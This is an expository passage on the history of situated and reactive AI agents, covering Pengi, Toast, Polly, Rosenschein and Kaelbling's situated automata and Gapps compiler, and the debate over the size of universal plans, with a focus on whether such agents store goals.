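Sonja's goals also differ from Pengi's. While Sonja fights the ghost, it has to retain something of the first instruction, or it would have no reason to continue towards the amulet in the room instead of taking the one outside. What it retains is a stored goal, because it specifies an outcome and guides Sonja's later movements. A person gave Sonja this goal during the game, and a different instruction would have replaced it with a different goal.

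### The objection that Pengi uses symbols after all

Vera and Simon (1993) argued in *Situated Action* that Pengi was an ordinary symbol system. They defined a symbol as a pattern that stands for something and gives the system access to it. By this definition, "the bee that is chasing me" is a symbol, even though it picks out different bees at different times. They also counted Pengi's markers as internal representations, since the markers are not attached to the bees themselves.

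For comparison, they used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to a target peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Their program finds the largest disk that isn't yet on the target peg. If it can't move that disk, it finds the largest disk in the way and sets the goal of moving that one to the remaining peg. With two disks, it moves the small one aside, then the large one to the target, and then the small one on top.

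The program needs no plan, and it continues correctly if someone rearranges the disks halfway through. It is also clearly a symbol system. Vera and Simon saw no difference in kind between "the largest disk not on the goal peg" and Pengi's descriptions of bees.

Agre's formal response was *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993). He had already answered a similar objection in his thesis, that Pengi's markers were simply variables. He replied that one could call them that, but only by using the word so broadly that it became almost useless. A variable connects a name to a value inside a machine, whereas a marker connects the agent to a thing in the world, and the interesting question is how the agent maintains that connection. Clancey objected in *Response to Vera and Simon* that the two had confused processes in the nervous system with the symbols that people write, read and manipulate.

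Vera and Simon were right that tracking a bee requires some change inside the agent. Agre didn't dispute this, and described Pengi as having just enough state to keep track of what mattered. The two sides largely agreed about the mechanism but disagreed about what to call it.

Calling Pengi symbolic has little bearing on whether it stores a goal. Vera and Simon wrote that purposeful action requires an internal representation of goals, but the simplest case they allowed was a single rule linking a situation to a response. The corridor robot has four such rules and no description of delivery, and calling the rules symbolic doesn't add one. The comparison with the Tower of Hanoi program is also imperfect, because that program stores a goal, one disk move at a time, and Pengi's gates have nowhere to store one.

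Their practical complaint was more serious. They expected a system like Pengi to ignore or mishandle surprises its designers hadn't provided for. They mentioned some early robots, similar to Brooks's, that found their way around buildings but failed badly when researchers took them outdoors. Agre had conceded much the same about the bees. If such an agent works only in certain surroundings, its designers need a way to say which ones.

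### Describing the surroundings

One thing Agre admired about planners was that their designers could prove that a correctly executed plan would reach its goal. He thought a mechanism that works only some of the time was unsatisfactory unless its designers could explain when it works. For Pengi, he and Chapman had explained this mostly in words.

In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill tried to describe lifeworlds mathematically. A *lifeworld* is an environment described in terms of the activities that usually go on in it. A cat and a cook in the same kitchen have different lifeworlds because they use the cupboards differently.

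People arrange their lifeworlds in ways that make decisions easier. Nobody can see whether a tongue depressor is sterile, but hospitals keep the sterile ones in paper wrappers and put the used ones in the bin, so a nurse can tell them apart at a glance. This works only as long as nobody puts a used one back in a wrapper.

The formal model simplifies the one given earlier for runs. An environment is a pair (*S*, *A*) of states and actions, and each action turns a state into exactly one next state. A function *p* from states to actions describes what the agent does. The problem is an achievement task with a set *G* of good states. If the agent reaches *G* and stays there, it solves the problem *and halts*.

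Their main tool is *reduction*, which lets a designer prove something about a simple environment and carry the result over to a complicated one. Let π be a function that turns each state of the complicated environment into a state of the simple one by leaving out details. It is a reduction if every simple action *a* has a counterpart *a*′ in the complicated environment such that, for every state *s*′,

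π(*a*′(*s*′)) = *a*(π(*s*′)).

Leaving out details with π has to give the same result whether we do it before or after an action. Take a kitchen with two fresh eggs, and let π keep only the state of the left one. If the cook breaks the left egg, the kitchen's state becomes (broken, fresh), which π turns into "broken". If we apply π first, we get a kitchen with one fresh egg, and breaking that egg also gives "broken". So a cook who knows how to cook the only egg in a kitchen can use the same method on either of two eggs. At each moment, the cook finds the corresponding simple state, looks up the action *p* gives for it, and performs the counterpart of that action.

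### Why Toast needs no plan

Agre and Horswill applied these tools to Toast, their simulation of a short-order cook. At each tick, Toast chooses some food it is already cooking and looks up the next action in a table. If the action needs a tool, Toast picks one of the right type. If the tool is dirty, Toast cleans it; otherwise, Toast performs the action.

In one run, Agre and Horswill gave Toast orders for an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, and told it to set the table and clean up. It put butter in a pan for the omelette. While the butter melted, it started the toast and began to set the table, then it went back to the omelette. Toast did this without a schedule or a plan for reaching its goals. It did have stored goals, though, because it kept a list of orders, each describing a finished dish.

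The first regularity that makes this possible is that every food goes through its states in a fixed sequence. An egg is fresh, then broken, beaten, cooked and burnt. Only one action moves it forward from each state, so Toast never has to search for a series of actions. A table would not be enough if a fresh egg could be beaten or boiled, because the right action would depend on which dish was ordered.

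Tools are different because a cook can wash a fork without affecting anything else in the kitchen, and using it for one dish doesn't prevent its use for another later. Agre and Horswill prove that a kitchen with tools like this reduces to one in which the tools are always clean, so Toast doesn't need to schedule them.

Bowls and stove burners aren't always free when a cook needs them. A bowl of batter has to stay full until the cook needs the batter. If a stove has only two burners, and two dishes each occupy one and need a second, neither dish can go any further. Cooks usually avoid the problem by having enough bowls and burners, but with fewer they would have to think ahead.

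Toast also has to identify which egg it is working on without a stored record. The first version treated any egg that was no longer fresh as in use. A later version treated eggs on the worktop or in the pan as in use, while idle eggs stayed in the refrigerator. Toast could look at the worktop and continue with what it found there, much as the corridor robot relied on the switch in its gripper. If someone else left a spare egg on the worktop, Toast would treat it as part of an order.

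Another version always works on the first unfinished egg in some fixed order, such as left to right. This provably keeps Toast on one egg until it is cooked. Finished eggs never become unfinished again, so an egg stops being the first unfinished one only when Toast finishes it. Without a fixed order, Toast might keep starting new eggs and never finish any.

Toast cooks several dishes at once by switching between them. Agre and Horswill prove that it will complete two tasks if the tasks involve separate objects and it never neglects either one forever. The objects in the first task still go through their usual states, with pauses while Toast works on the second.

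The proof assumes that the agent can always leave everything as it is by doing nothing. Agre and Horswill point out that this assumption is not trivial. A pancake on a hot burner keeps cooking while the cook is busy elsewhere. The theorem guarantees that Toast will get back to the pancake at some point, but by then it may have burnt, and no action turns a burnt pancake into a cooked one.

Agre and Horswill also acknowledge that people don't always use things in the customary way. Someone may open a tin with the handle of a spoon or use a book as a writing surface. An analysis that treats the spoon only as something for stirring does not cover these other uses.

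### Horswill's robot Polly

Toast's kitchen was a simulation, so the programmers could make the regularities true. Ian Horswill applied the same approach to a real robot, Polly, which gave tours of the MIT AI laboratory in the early 1990s. In his method, the designer starts with a general design that would work in many places, states facts about the robot's habitat, and uses each fact to replace a part of the design that needs a lot of computation with one that needs less and does the same job there.

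A general robot might avoid obstacles by using its cameras to measure the distance to every visible surface. In Polly's laboratory, the floor was flat and most obstacles stood on it, so the lower an obstacle's base appeared in the camera image, the nearer the obstacle was. This let the robot compare distances without measuring them. The carpet was also plain, so anything with a visible edge or texture was probably not carpet. Polly could therefore scan each column of the image from the bottom up until it met texture. The height at which it stopped indicated how much free floor there was in that direction.

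We can also use the two facts to predict how the robot will fail. A patterned rug or a sharp line of sunlight violates the assumption about the carpet, so the robot will avoid an obstacle that isn't there. An overhanging tabletop violates the assumption that obstacles stand on the floor. Its edge appears higher in the image than the base of an obstacle at the same distance would, so the robot will overestimate its distance and may run into it.

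## Rosenschein: compiling a stated goal into a machine that does not store it

Horswill stated facts about Polly's laboratory and used them to simplify the robot's program by hand. Stanley Rosenschein wanted a compiler to do this kind of work. The designer would describe the agent's surroundings and goal in symbolic logic, and the compiler would turn the description into a circuit. All the symbolic reasoning would happen before the agent ran, and the finished circuit would contain no formulas.

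Rosenschein directed the artificial intelligence centre at SRI International, the successor to the institute that built Shakey. He developed *situated-automata theory* there with Leslie Kaelbling, and they continued the work at Teleos Research, a company he founded in 1988. The theory treats the agent and its surroundings as two automata, or state machines, that affect each other.

### Carrying information

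If a circuit contains no sentences, its designer needs another way to define what its signals mean. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts two accounts of what it is for a machine to know a fact. On the usual account, the machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing it or can derive one from other stored sentences. On Rosenschein's account, whether the machine knows a fact depends on how its state is related to the state of its environment over time.

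Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990) give the exact definition in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*. A machine variable *x* *carries the information* that *p* in a world state *s*, written *K*(*x*, *p*), if *p* is true in every possible world state where *x* has the same value as it has in *s*. The variable may be a single bit or the machine's whole internal state. The statement *p* may be about the past, so moments with different histories must count as different world states.

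A simple example is the switch in the corridor robot's gripper, whose reading we'll call the carrying bit. The sample starts on cell 4, and only the robot moves it. Whenever the bit is on, the robot must have visited cell 4, so the bit carries this information even though the robot keeps no record of its visits. When the bit is off, we can't tell whether the robot has been to cell 4, because the bit is off both before the first pickup and after the drop. But we can tell that the sample is on cell 0 or cell 4, because the robot only drops it at the base.

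Now suppose we keep the robot's wiring and change only the assumption about the environment, so that a visitor may put the sample on cell 2. The robot could then pick it up there and turn back without reaching cell 4, so the bit no longer carries the information about the visit. This is true even in a run where the visitor never comes and the robot fetches the sample from cell 4, because the definition covers every possible state.

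Changing the robot's own rules can have the same effect. If the robot sometimes dropped the sample halfway along the corridor, an empty gripper would no longer imply that the sample is at one end.

### Knowledge without stored sentences

Logicians often describe ideal knowledge with a system called S5. Its main axioms, written for a machine variable, are:

- *K*(*x*, *p*) → *p*: whatever *x* carries is true;
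- *K*(*x*, *p* → *q*) → (*K*(*x*, *p*) → *K*(*x*, *q*)): *x* carries the consequences of what it carries;
- *K*(*x*, *p*) → *K*(*x*, *K*(*x*, *p*)): if *x* carries *p*, it carries the information that it does;
- ¬*K*(*x*, *p*) → *K*(*x*, ¬*K*(*x*, *p*)): if *x* doesn't carry *p*, it carries the information that it doesn't.

The logic S5 requires a machine to know every consequence of what it knows. This is very demanding for a machine that stores sentences, since every sentence has infinitely many consequences. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) pointed out in *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties* that a machine can satisfy S5 without storing any formulas if we define knowledge by the correlation between the machine's state and the world.

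The proof groups the possible world states by the value of *x*. *K*(*x*, *p*) is true in a state exactly when *p* is true throughout that state's group. Every state belongs to its own group, which gives the first axiom. If *p* → *q* and *p* are both true throughout a group, then so is *q*, which gives the second. Whether *K*(*x*, *p*) is true depends only on the group, so it is true in all of a group's states or false in all of them, which gives the last two axioms.

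The carrying bit therefore carries every logical consequence of "the robot has visited cell 4". Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, stress that the time a circuit needs to update a value does not depend on how hard these consequences would be to derive, so a bit can carry a complicated fact and still update in one clock tick.

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, called this notion of knowledge *external*, because the machine can't answer questions with it. It is a tool for the designer. They also showed how much this kind of knowledge depends on assumptions about the system. Suppose Alice sends Bob "Hello" over a line that may be down, and the message arrives. Bob now knows that the line is up. Alice doesn't know whether it is up, but she knows that either it is up and Bob knows this, or it is down and Bob doesn't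 know that it is down.

If the statement is "it is raining in San Francisco" instead of "the line is up", Fagin and colleagues' analysis implies that Alice can never be in the corresponding state of knowledge. This result assumes that the weather doesn't affect the line, that Alice and Bob observe what they can of the weather before exchanging honest messages, and that neither ever forgets anything. The S5 axioms hold in both cases, but the second case obeys further laws. A designer who wants to know what a machine can know therefore has to describe the system as well as the logic.

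### Goals as information

Kaelbling and Rosenschein divided goals into static and dynamic. A *static goal* is a fixed condition that the designer builds the agent's behaviour to make true. They called it "nothing more than a specification" and thought it somewhat superfluous to attribute it to the agent. Delivery in the corridor and the thermostat's warm room are static goals. A *dynamic goal* changes while the agent runs, as the robot Toto's destination does.

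They defined dynamic goals in terms of information. Let *N*, for "Nirvana", be a fixed top-level goal. A variable *x* has the goal *p* if it carries the information that *p* implies *N*:

*G*(*x*, *p*) = *K*(*x*, *p* → *N*).

Suppose *N* is "the agent finds food", and a variable carries the information that there is a sandwich in the right drawer and an apple in the left. Given that information, opening either drawer implies finding food, so the variable has the goal of opening the right drawer and also the goal of opening the left. If the circuit computes a second variable from the first and drops the information about the apple, the second variable has only the goal of opening the right drawer. Kaelbling and Rosenschein therefore compared committing to a subgoal with forgetting the other ways to reach the goal.

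The definition also yields a rule for finding subgoals. If *x* has the goal *q*, and carries the information that *p* implies *q*, then it has the goal *p*:

*K*(*x*, *p* → *q*) → (*G*(*x*, *q*) → *G*(*x*, *p*)).

This holds because, in every possible state where *x* has its present value, *p* implies *q* and *q* implies *N*. So *p* implies *N* in all those states, which is what *G*(*x*, *p*) means. STRIPS similarly worked backwards from goals to subgoals, but it had to start from a stored formula.

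However, the definition counts far too many things as goals. In the corridor without visitors, let *N* be "the sample lies on cell 0". When the carrying bit is off, it carries the information that the sample is not on cell 2. A false statement implies everything in this logic, so "the sample lies on cell 2" implies *N* in every possible state where the bit is off. Under the definition, the robot then has the goal of the sample lying on cell 2, a state that the designer's maintenance task ruled out.

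The opposite problem arises after delivery, when every statement counts as a goal, including "the robot is on cell 3". This is because the robot's three readings then carry the information that *N* is true, and every statement implies a true statement.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein noticed part of this. They say in a footnote that a contradiction is always a goal under their definition, and that they are only interested in non-trivial goals, but they don't define "non-trivial". If the term excludes only contradictions, the sample on cell 2 still counts as a goal, because it isn't a contradiction.

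A stricter reading would exclude *p* whenever *x* carries the information that *p* is false, and exclude everything once *x* carries *N*. This would solve both problems, but it would also exclude the real goal, because while the robot is carrying the sample home, the bit carries the information that the sample does not yet lie on cell 0.

Making the goals about the future, so that *p* and *N* both become "the sample will lie on cell 0", does not fix this if the robot is certain to deliver the sample. Its readings then already carry this information on the way home, so everything counts as a goal again. The definition works best while the designer is still choosing a controller, because the possible states then include runs in which the robot fails. It is a poor test of which goals a finished agent has.

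Kaelbling and Rosenschein mainly wanted dynamic goals to make design easier. A designer can write the action part of an agent as a function *f*′(*g*, *i*) of a current goal *g* and current information *i*. The goal must itself come from the agent's information and its static goal *g*₀, so there is always an equivalent function without a goal input:

*f*(*i*) = *f*′(extract(*i*, *g*₀), *i*).

In the corridor, "extract" could return "reach the base" when the robot is carrying the sample and "reach the sample" when it isn't, and *f*′ could choose the next step towards that place. Once the designer adds picking up and dropping, the robot behaves exactly as it does under its four rules. A designer can therefore describe an agent as having changing goals even though the agent stores none of them.

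### Rex and Ruler

Brooks named synthesis as one of the methods that designers of his kind of robot lacked. Kaelbling and Rosenschein built tools that could do some of it. The first was Rex, which the *Rex Programmer's Manual* (Kaelbling and Wilson, 1988) describes as a set of Lisp functions for defining simple machines and combining them into complex ones. A Rex program produces a description of a digital circuit that delivers an output on every clock tick. *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988) reports that SRI's mobile robot ran on such programs and updated its state many times a second.

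Rex is a low-level language, so Kaelbling and Rosenschein added two others on top of it. Ruler produces the perception component, which holds all the agent's memory and keeps track of the world. Gapps produces the action component, which has no memory and turns the current information into commands. Brooks instead used layers that each have their own perception and action. Kaelbling and Rosenschein agreed that this layering keeps designers from building more perception than a behaviour needs, but they thought it encouraged very specific behaviours that are hard to recombine.

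In Kaelbling's example of Ruler, which appears in the 1994 survey page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling – situated automata*, the designer supplies these statements:

- input: if bit 1 is on, it is raining;
- fact: rain makes the ground wet;
- change over time: wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out;
- desired output: if the output bit is on, the ground is wet.

Ruler then constructs a circuit whose output has this meaning. The example doesn't mention a sun sensor, but suppose that there is a second input bit that is on whenever the sun is out. The circuit could then be

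wet = rain OR (wet on the previous tick AND NOT sun).

| Weather | Rain bit | Sun bit | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | on | off | on |
| Cloud after the rain | off | off | on |
| Sun | off | on | off |
| Cloud after the sun | off | off | off |

In the second row, the circuit stores one bit to record that the ground is wet. It does not contain the designer's general facts about rain and sun. In the last two rows, the ground may be wet or dry, because the designer never said how quickly it dries. When the output is off, it therefore carries no information about the ground.

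Signals can carry more than yes-or-no facts. In one of Rosenschein's examples, a bit and an integer represent a lower bound on Fred's age. If the bit is on and the integer is 14, Fred is at least 14. When the circuit has two lower bounds, it keeps the larger one. If the designer adds that people can vote at 18, the compiler can also produce a signal for whether Fred is known to be old enough to vote.

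Rosenschein proved by induction that such circuits stay correct. The starting value represents something true of the starting state. At each later tick, the circuit computes a new value from its inputs and its old value. If those were correct, what the new value represents must be true at that tick. The proof assumes that the sensors are right and that the designer's facts about the world are true. If someone sprays the rain sensor with a hose, the output may come on while the ground is dry.

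The compiler finds these circuits by proving theorems from the designer's facts. If the designer stops it early, the circuit is still correct but may carry less information than it could have. With an unrestricted language for describing the environment, the search can be undecidable, so Ruler accepts only simple if-then rules. Rosenschein reports success on several small examples of tracking objects and combining information, which is limited evidence of how well the method would work in a busy office.

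Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, also worked on uncertain information. When information is certain, if one variable carries *p* and another carries *q*, the two together carry both, so designers can build parts of the perception component separately. Probabilities don't combine so easily, because something very likely given one reading may be very unlikely given that reading and a second one.

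### Gapps

The designer gives Gapps a top-level goal and a set of rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. There are three basic types of goal:

- *do*(*a*): perform the action *a*;
- *ach*(*p*): make *p* true as soon as possible;
- *maint*(*p*): if *p* is true, keep it true for as long as possible.

The designer can combine these with "and", "or", "not" and "if". A reduction rule replaces one goal with another. For example, being at an office reduces to facing it if the robot isn't facing it, and to moving towards it otherwise.

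The compiler produces a *program*, which is a set of pairs (*c*, *a*) of a condition and an action. An action may set several outputs at once, such as the speeds of the wheels and the words the robot speaks, or leave some of them open. The compiler works through the goal as follows:

1. For *do*(*a*), it makes one pair whose condition is always true. The action sets one output and leaves the others open.
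2. For "*G* or *H*", it pools the pairs for *G* and *H*.
3. For "if *c* then *G*, otherwise *H*", it adds *c* to the conditions for *G* and "not *c*" to the conditions for *H*, and pools the pairs.
4. For "*G* and *H*", it combines each pair for *G* with each pair for *H*. The new pair requires both conditions, and it applies only when the two actions agree on every output that both of them set.
5. For *ach*(*p*) or *maint*(*p*), it finds every matching reduction rule, compiles the goals that the rules give, and pools the results.

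The final circuit tests the conditions in a fixed order and performs the action for the first one that is true. If none is true, it signals an error.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein use the example of a robot that should have a hammer and a saw at the same time. If the robot has one hand for each tool, getting a tool reduces to driving towards it and closing the matching hand on contact, and keeping it reduces to holding that hand closed.

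If the designer just joins "get the hammer" and "get the saw" with "and", the compiler has to combine driving towards the hammer with driving towards the saw. When the tools are in different rooms, these commands conflict, so step 4 leaves no action. The joined goal is also too weak, because the robot could put down the hammer before fetching the saw. The designer therefore adds a rule for having both at once. If the robot has one tool, it should keep it and get the other. If it has neither, it should get the closer one.

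| Condition | Wheels | Hammer hand | Saw hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the hammer | towards the saw | hold closed | close on contact |
| Has only the saw | towards the hammer | close on contact | hold closed |
| Has neither, hammer is closer | towards the hammer | close on contact | left open |
| Has neither, hammer is not closer | towards the saw | left open | close on contact |

"Left open" means the program doesn't set that output, so the compiler fills in an arbitrary value. In the first row, the actions for keeping the hammer and getting the saw merge without conflict because they set different outputs. The circuit contains no formula for having both tools and no record of which step it has reached. If someone takes the hammer away, one of the last two rows applies.

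Gapps can also rank goals. Kaelbling describes a robot that should avoid crashing, get a block into room 3 and not bother people, in that order of importance. The robot normally pushes the block. If the block is in a corner where the robot can't push it without touching a wall, no action satisfies all three goals, so the robot drops the last one and asks a person to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing. The compiler put the conditions in order of priority before the robot started, so the robot doesn't reconsider its goals when it changes what it does, though it might appear to.

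### What the correctness proof guarantees

Kaelbling and Rosenschein proved that the Gapps compiler is correct. The value of this result depends on their definition of when an action *leads to* a goal. An action leads to *ach*(*p*) if performing it is consistent with *p* eventually becoming true. It leads to *maint*(*p*) if, whenever *p* is true, the action ensures that *p* will be true at the next tick.

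A program *weakly satisfies* a goal if each of the program's actions leads to the goal whenever the corresponding condition is true. It *strongly satisfies* the goal if it also has an action for every situation. The theorem is that for any goal and any set of reduction rules, the compiled program weakly satisfies the goal.

Weak satisfaction doesn't require the program to do anything. If the designer asks Gapps for a robot that does not perform a certain action, Gapps returns an empty program. An empty program has no wrong actions, so it weakly satisfies every goal.

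Even strong satisfaction doesn't guarantee that an agent will achieve the goal. Suppose the corridor robot's designer reduces "bring the sample to the base" to "if at base, step right; otherwise, step left". The robot will step back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever. After each step it could still fetch the sample, so each step is consistent with eventual delivery. The program has an action for every situation and strongly satisfies the goal, but the robot never delivers the sample.

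Kaelbling and Rosenschein recognised that their definition might seem too weak. They would have preferred to require real progress, but found it difficult to define it in a way that works for every task. They let designers use a stricter definition for a particular task, for example by requiring each action to reduce the remaining distance.

Goals joined by "and" weaken the guarantee further, because an action that leads to each of two goals counts as leading to both. Suppose the robot's battery will last for only one trip, and the hammer and saw are in different buildings. Waiting is consistent with eventually getting either tool, so it counts as leading to both, even though the robot cannot get both.

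The guarantee for maintenance goals is much stronger. If *p* is true at the start and the program strongly satisfies *maint*(*p*), each action keeps *p* true for one more tick, so *p* stays true for the whole run. Brooks's proposed check on wall-following uses the same reasoning.

In both cases, the proof depends on the designer's reduction rules, which the compiler doesn't check. According to Kaelbling, a rule means that any action leading to the new goal also leads to the old one. In the 1990 paper, she and Rosenschein describe the new goal as implying the old one, which is a stronger condition. Their example doesn't meet it, since a robot can face an office without being there. A rule that assumes the robot can brake within one tick might be true on carpet and false on a wet floor. The perception component also has to be right about which conditions are true.

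Kaelbling added a feature that lets a designer have Gapps average two conflicting velocities instead of rejecting them, so that a robot heads for its destination while veering away from obstacles, much as Allen did. The original argument doesn't cover this feature. The original method combines two actions only if the result is acceptable to both programs, but the average of a safe velocity and a fast one may not be safe. Kaelbling suggested a safer version that averages two velocities only if they point in broadly similar directions.

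She found Gapps very useful for programming SRI's mobile robot to navigate, partly because she could test each behaviour separately. She reports no figures for how often the robot reached its destination.

### Goals that arrive at run time

So far, the designer has fixed the goal before compiling it. To let people give a robot new goals while it runs, Kaelbling gives it the static goal of following orders. One rule reduces this to achieving whatever the current command specifies. Other rules translate each type of command into a goal, so a command to move becomes the goal of being at the destination given in the command.

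The static goal is still only in the specification, but the robot may have to store the destination. If a person holds up a sign with a room number for the whole trip, the robot can read the number at every tick, as the corridor robot reads its switch. If the person says the number only once, the perception component has to keep it in a register until the robot arrives. The stored number describes an outcome, and the circuit uses it to choose each movement, so it is a stored goal, like the instruction Sonja retained while fighting the ghost.

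Rosenschein and Kaelbling had argued in *Integrating planning and reactive control* (1989) that the difference between planned and reactive behaviour is "largely in the eye of the beholder". They treated a plan as bits that control another part of the machine, and pointed out that a system that seems to make plans can also be described as one that maps situations to actions. We can likewise describe the register as carrying the information that someone has asked for room 12, or as having the goal of being in room 12. But the register exists under either description, and changing its number once would send its robot to a different room, whereas the corridor robot has no stored value that we could change to make it deliver the sample somewhere else.

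Orders of this kind have to belong to a few types the designer anticipated. To allow more variety, Kaelbling and Rosenschein proposed applying the reduction rules while the agent runs. If the rules are fixed and never refer back to themselves, a circuit can still do this in a fixed time, which depends on the longest chain of rules. If they do refer back to themselves, the designer has to limit how many the agent can apply before it acts. An agent that learns new rules needs general-purpose machinery for working with goals.

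They also allowed for a planner, which they placed in the perception component because a planner determines that a certain sequence of actions would reach the goal. The planner has to keep checking the facts its plan depends on and start again if one of them changes, so it might never finish in a world that changes quickly. Kaelbling later wrote in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents* (1993) that symbolic representations are often inefficient and hard to keep correct, but are preferable in some cases.

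An agent that has a planner and receives goals at run time stores those goals much as Shakey did. Unlike Shakey, it can act before it has a plan. In one Gapps program, a robot that has no plan yet sits still if it has plenty of time, and otherwise drives roughly toward the room.

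## How large such a controller must be, and how hard it is to find

Kaelbling and Rosenschein proved that Gapps compiles goals correctly, but their theorem puts no limit on the size of the circuit. An agent that doesn't plan needs a response ready for every situation it might face, and there may be more responses than any machine can store. In 1989 this worry led to a public dispute over a design by Marcel Schoppers.

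### A plan for every situation

STRIPS planned a sequence of actions from one starting state to a goal. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed giving the planner only the goal and having it work out in advance how the robot should react to each situation the planner could anticipate. The result, which he called a *universal plan*, covers every ordinary plan for the goal, and the environment's behaviour determines which part the robot uses.

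In a later patent, *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, Schoppers describes his test problem. A robot arm has to build a tower with block A on block B and B on block C. A baby at the same table knocks over towers, snatches blocks from the robot's hand and throws them at it. The robot may not touch the baby or snatch the blocks back.

The planner works backwards from "A is on B". Lowering the arm will achieve this if the robot is holding A, the arm is over B and nothing is on top of B. Each of these conditions becomes a subgoal with its own action and conditions, so the plan grows into a tree. While running, the robot compares the tree with its sensor readings and works on a subgoal that is unmet but achievable. If the baby takes A, "holding A" becomes false and the robot has to get hold of a block again. Extra rules order the subgoals. For example, B has to go onto C before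 A goes onto B, because the gripper can lift only one block at a time.

A program that follows this tree reads descriptions of outcomes, so it has stored goals. Matthew Ginsberg defined a universal plan more generally, as any function from situations to actions that the agent can perform immediately. A table with one action for each situation fits this definition and doesn't need to describe a goal, but its size is a drawback.

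### Ginsberg's count

Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, supposed that a robot has *n* yes-or-no sensors and that every combination of readings can occur, which gives 2ⁿ situations. Ten sensors give 1,024 situations and a hundred give more than 10³⁰, far too many to list in a table. But a small circuit might compute the same actions without listing the situations, so Ginsberg compared the number of possible tables with the number of small circuits.

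Take the simplest case, in which the robot only decides whether or not to act. Each situation then has two possible answers, so the number of tables is 2 to the power 2ⁿ. To describe a circuit of *g* gates with two inputs each, we choose one of 16 types for each gate, a source for each of its inputs, and a source for the circuit's output. The sources are the *n* sensors and the *g* gates, so there are at most

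16ᵍ · (*g* + *n*)²ᵍ⁺¹

circuits. With 20 sensors there are 1,048,576 situations, and the number of tables is 2 to the power 1,048,576. The formula allows only about 2 to the power 306,000 circuits with 10,000 gates. Almost no table for 20 sensors therefore has a circuit that small. Ginsberg concluded that the number of gates must in general grow on the order of 2ⁿ, and that an agent has to do some of its thinking while it runs.

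The count is correct for tables picked arbitrarily, but designers don't pick tables that way. Ginsberg accepted that a particular table could be much simpler than average, as in the extreme case where a sensor reports "you should take action 1 now". He doubted that interesting tasks were simple in this way. For example, someone whose tower the baby keeps disturbing might carry two blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the right choice could depend on whose baby it is.

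Ginsberg also gave the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements of the blocks. Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for this task, but it used sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move next. Ginsberg thought that working out what these sensors reported was the difficult part of the task.

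His conclusion was narrower than his subtitle, "An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea". He thought approximately correct tables were reasonable for playing a video game, as Pengi did, and he did not object to preparing for all the reasonably likely events.

### Chapman's 152 gates

Chapman replied that the same count would rule out vision, because pixels can be combined in a huge number of ways. Vision is possible because the function from images to what they show is highly structured, and he expected the same of the function from perception to action. Ginsberg had relied on a similar point about planning. A computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, and he thought planning could work only because the world is fairly predictable.

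Chapman then spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies whatever stack of blocks stands furthest to the right. His example has 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them. Like Pengi, it has a visual system with markers and a central circuit, which here has only 152 gates. Blockhead works as follows:

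1. It puts a marker on the bottom block of the stack it is copying.
2. It finds a block with the same letter to use in the copy.
3. If other blocks are on top of that one, it moves them to the table, starting with the highest.
4. It adds the block to the copy.
5. It moves the first marker up by one block. If the marker is now over empty space, the copy is finished. Otherwise, Blockhead goes back to finding a matching block.

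When Blockhead clears a block, it makes no difference which blocks are on top. The circuit therefore treats an enormous number of arrangements alike.

The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. Ginsberg could have objected that the difficult part was again left to the sensors. But Blockhead's visual operators, such as finding a block with a given letter or moving a marker upwards, would be useful for many tasks, whereas Nilsson's sensors were designed for this one. The markers also give Blockhead some memory, so it isn't a universal plan by Ginsberg's definition. Blockhead doesn't contradict the count, but it is good evidence that a Pengi-like machine can build this tower with a small circuit.

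Blockhead's goal is on the table, in the stack it is copying. That stack describes the finished tower, and the program reads it one letter at a time. The robot that follows a sign with a room number uses its surroundings in the same way.

Schoppers also defended universal plans. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) presents them as trading storage space for faster reactions. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) rejected Ginsberg's estimate because it assumes the sensors are independent. In a blocks world they aren't, since a block with something on it can't also be clear. He found that a world of *N* blocks has about *N*ᴺ states, but his universal plans grew only in proportion to *N*³. For 45 blocks, *N*ᴺ is about 10⁷⁴ and *N*³ is 91,125. The plans stayed small because their rules contained variables, so one rule could cover clearing any block, much as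 "the bee I am attacking" could refer to any bee.

### What the size theorems settled

Ginsberg showed that most tables need huge circuits, and his critics showed that some useful ones don't, but neither had a general result about tasks that a planner might face. To get one, researchers used computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

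A resource is *polynomial* if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. An *NP-complete* problem is one of the hardest in NP, and no polynomial-time method solves it unless P = NP.

In 1994 Bart Selman proved, under one assumption, that some blocks-world goal has no small, fast universal plan that always takes the fewest moves. The assumption is that no collection of small, fast programs, with one program for each problem size, can solve the problems in NP. Blockhead is not a counterexample, because it doesn't try to minimise its moves. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* shows that for ordinary planners, also, finding some plan is easy but finding a shortest one is NP-hard, which means at least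 as hard as every problem in NP.

Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, removed the demand for shortest plans. They required a universal plan to be

- small, with polynomial storage and working memory;
- fast, with polynomial time to choose each action;
- sound, so that it chooses only possible actions and reports success exactly when the goal is true;
- complete, so that it reaches the goal from every state where that is possible.

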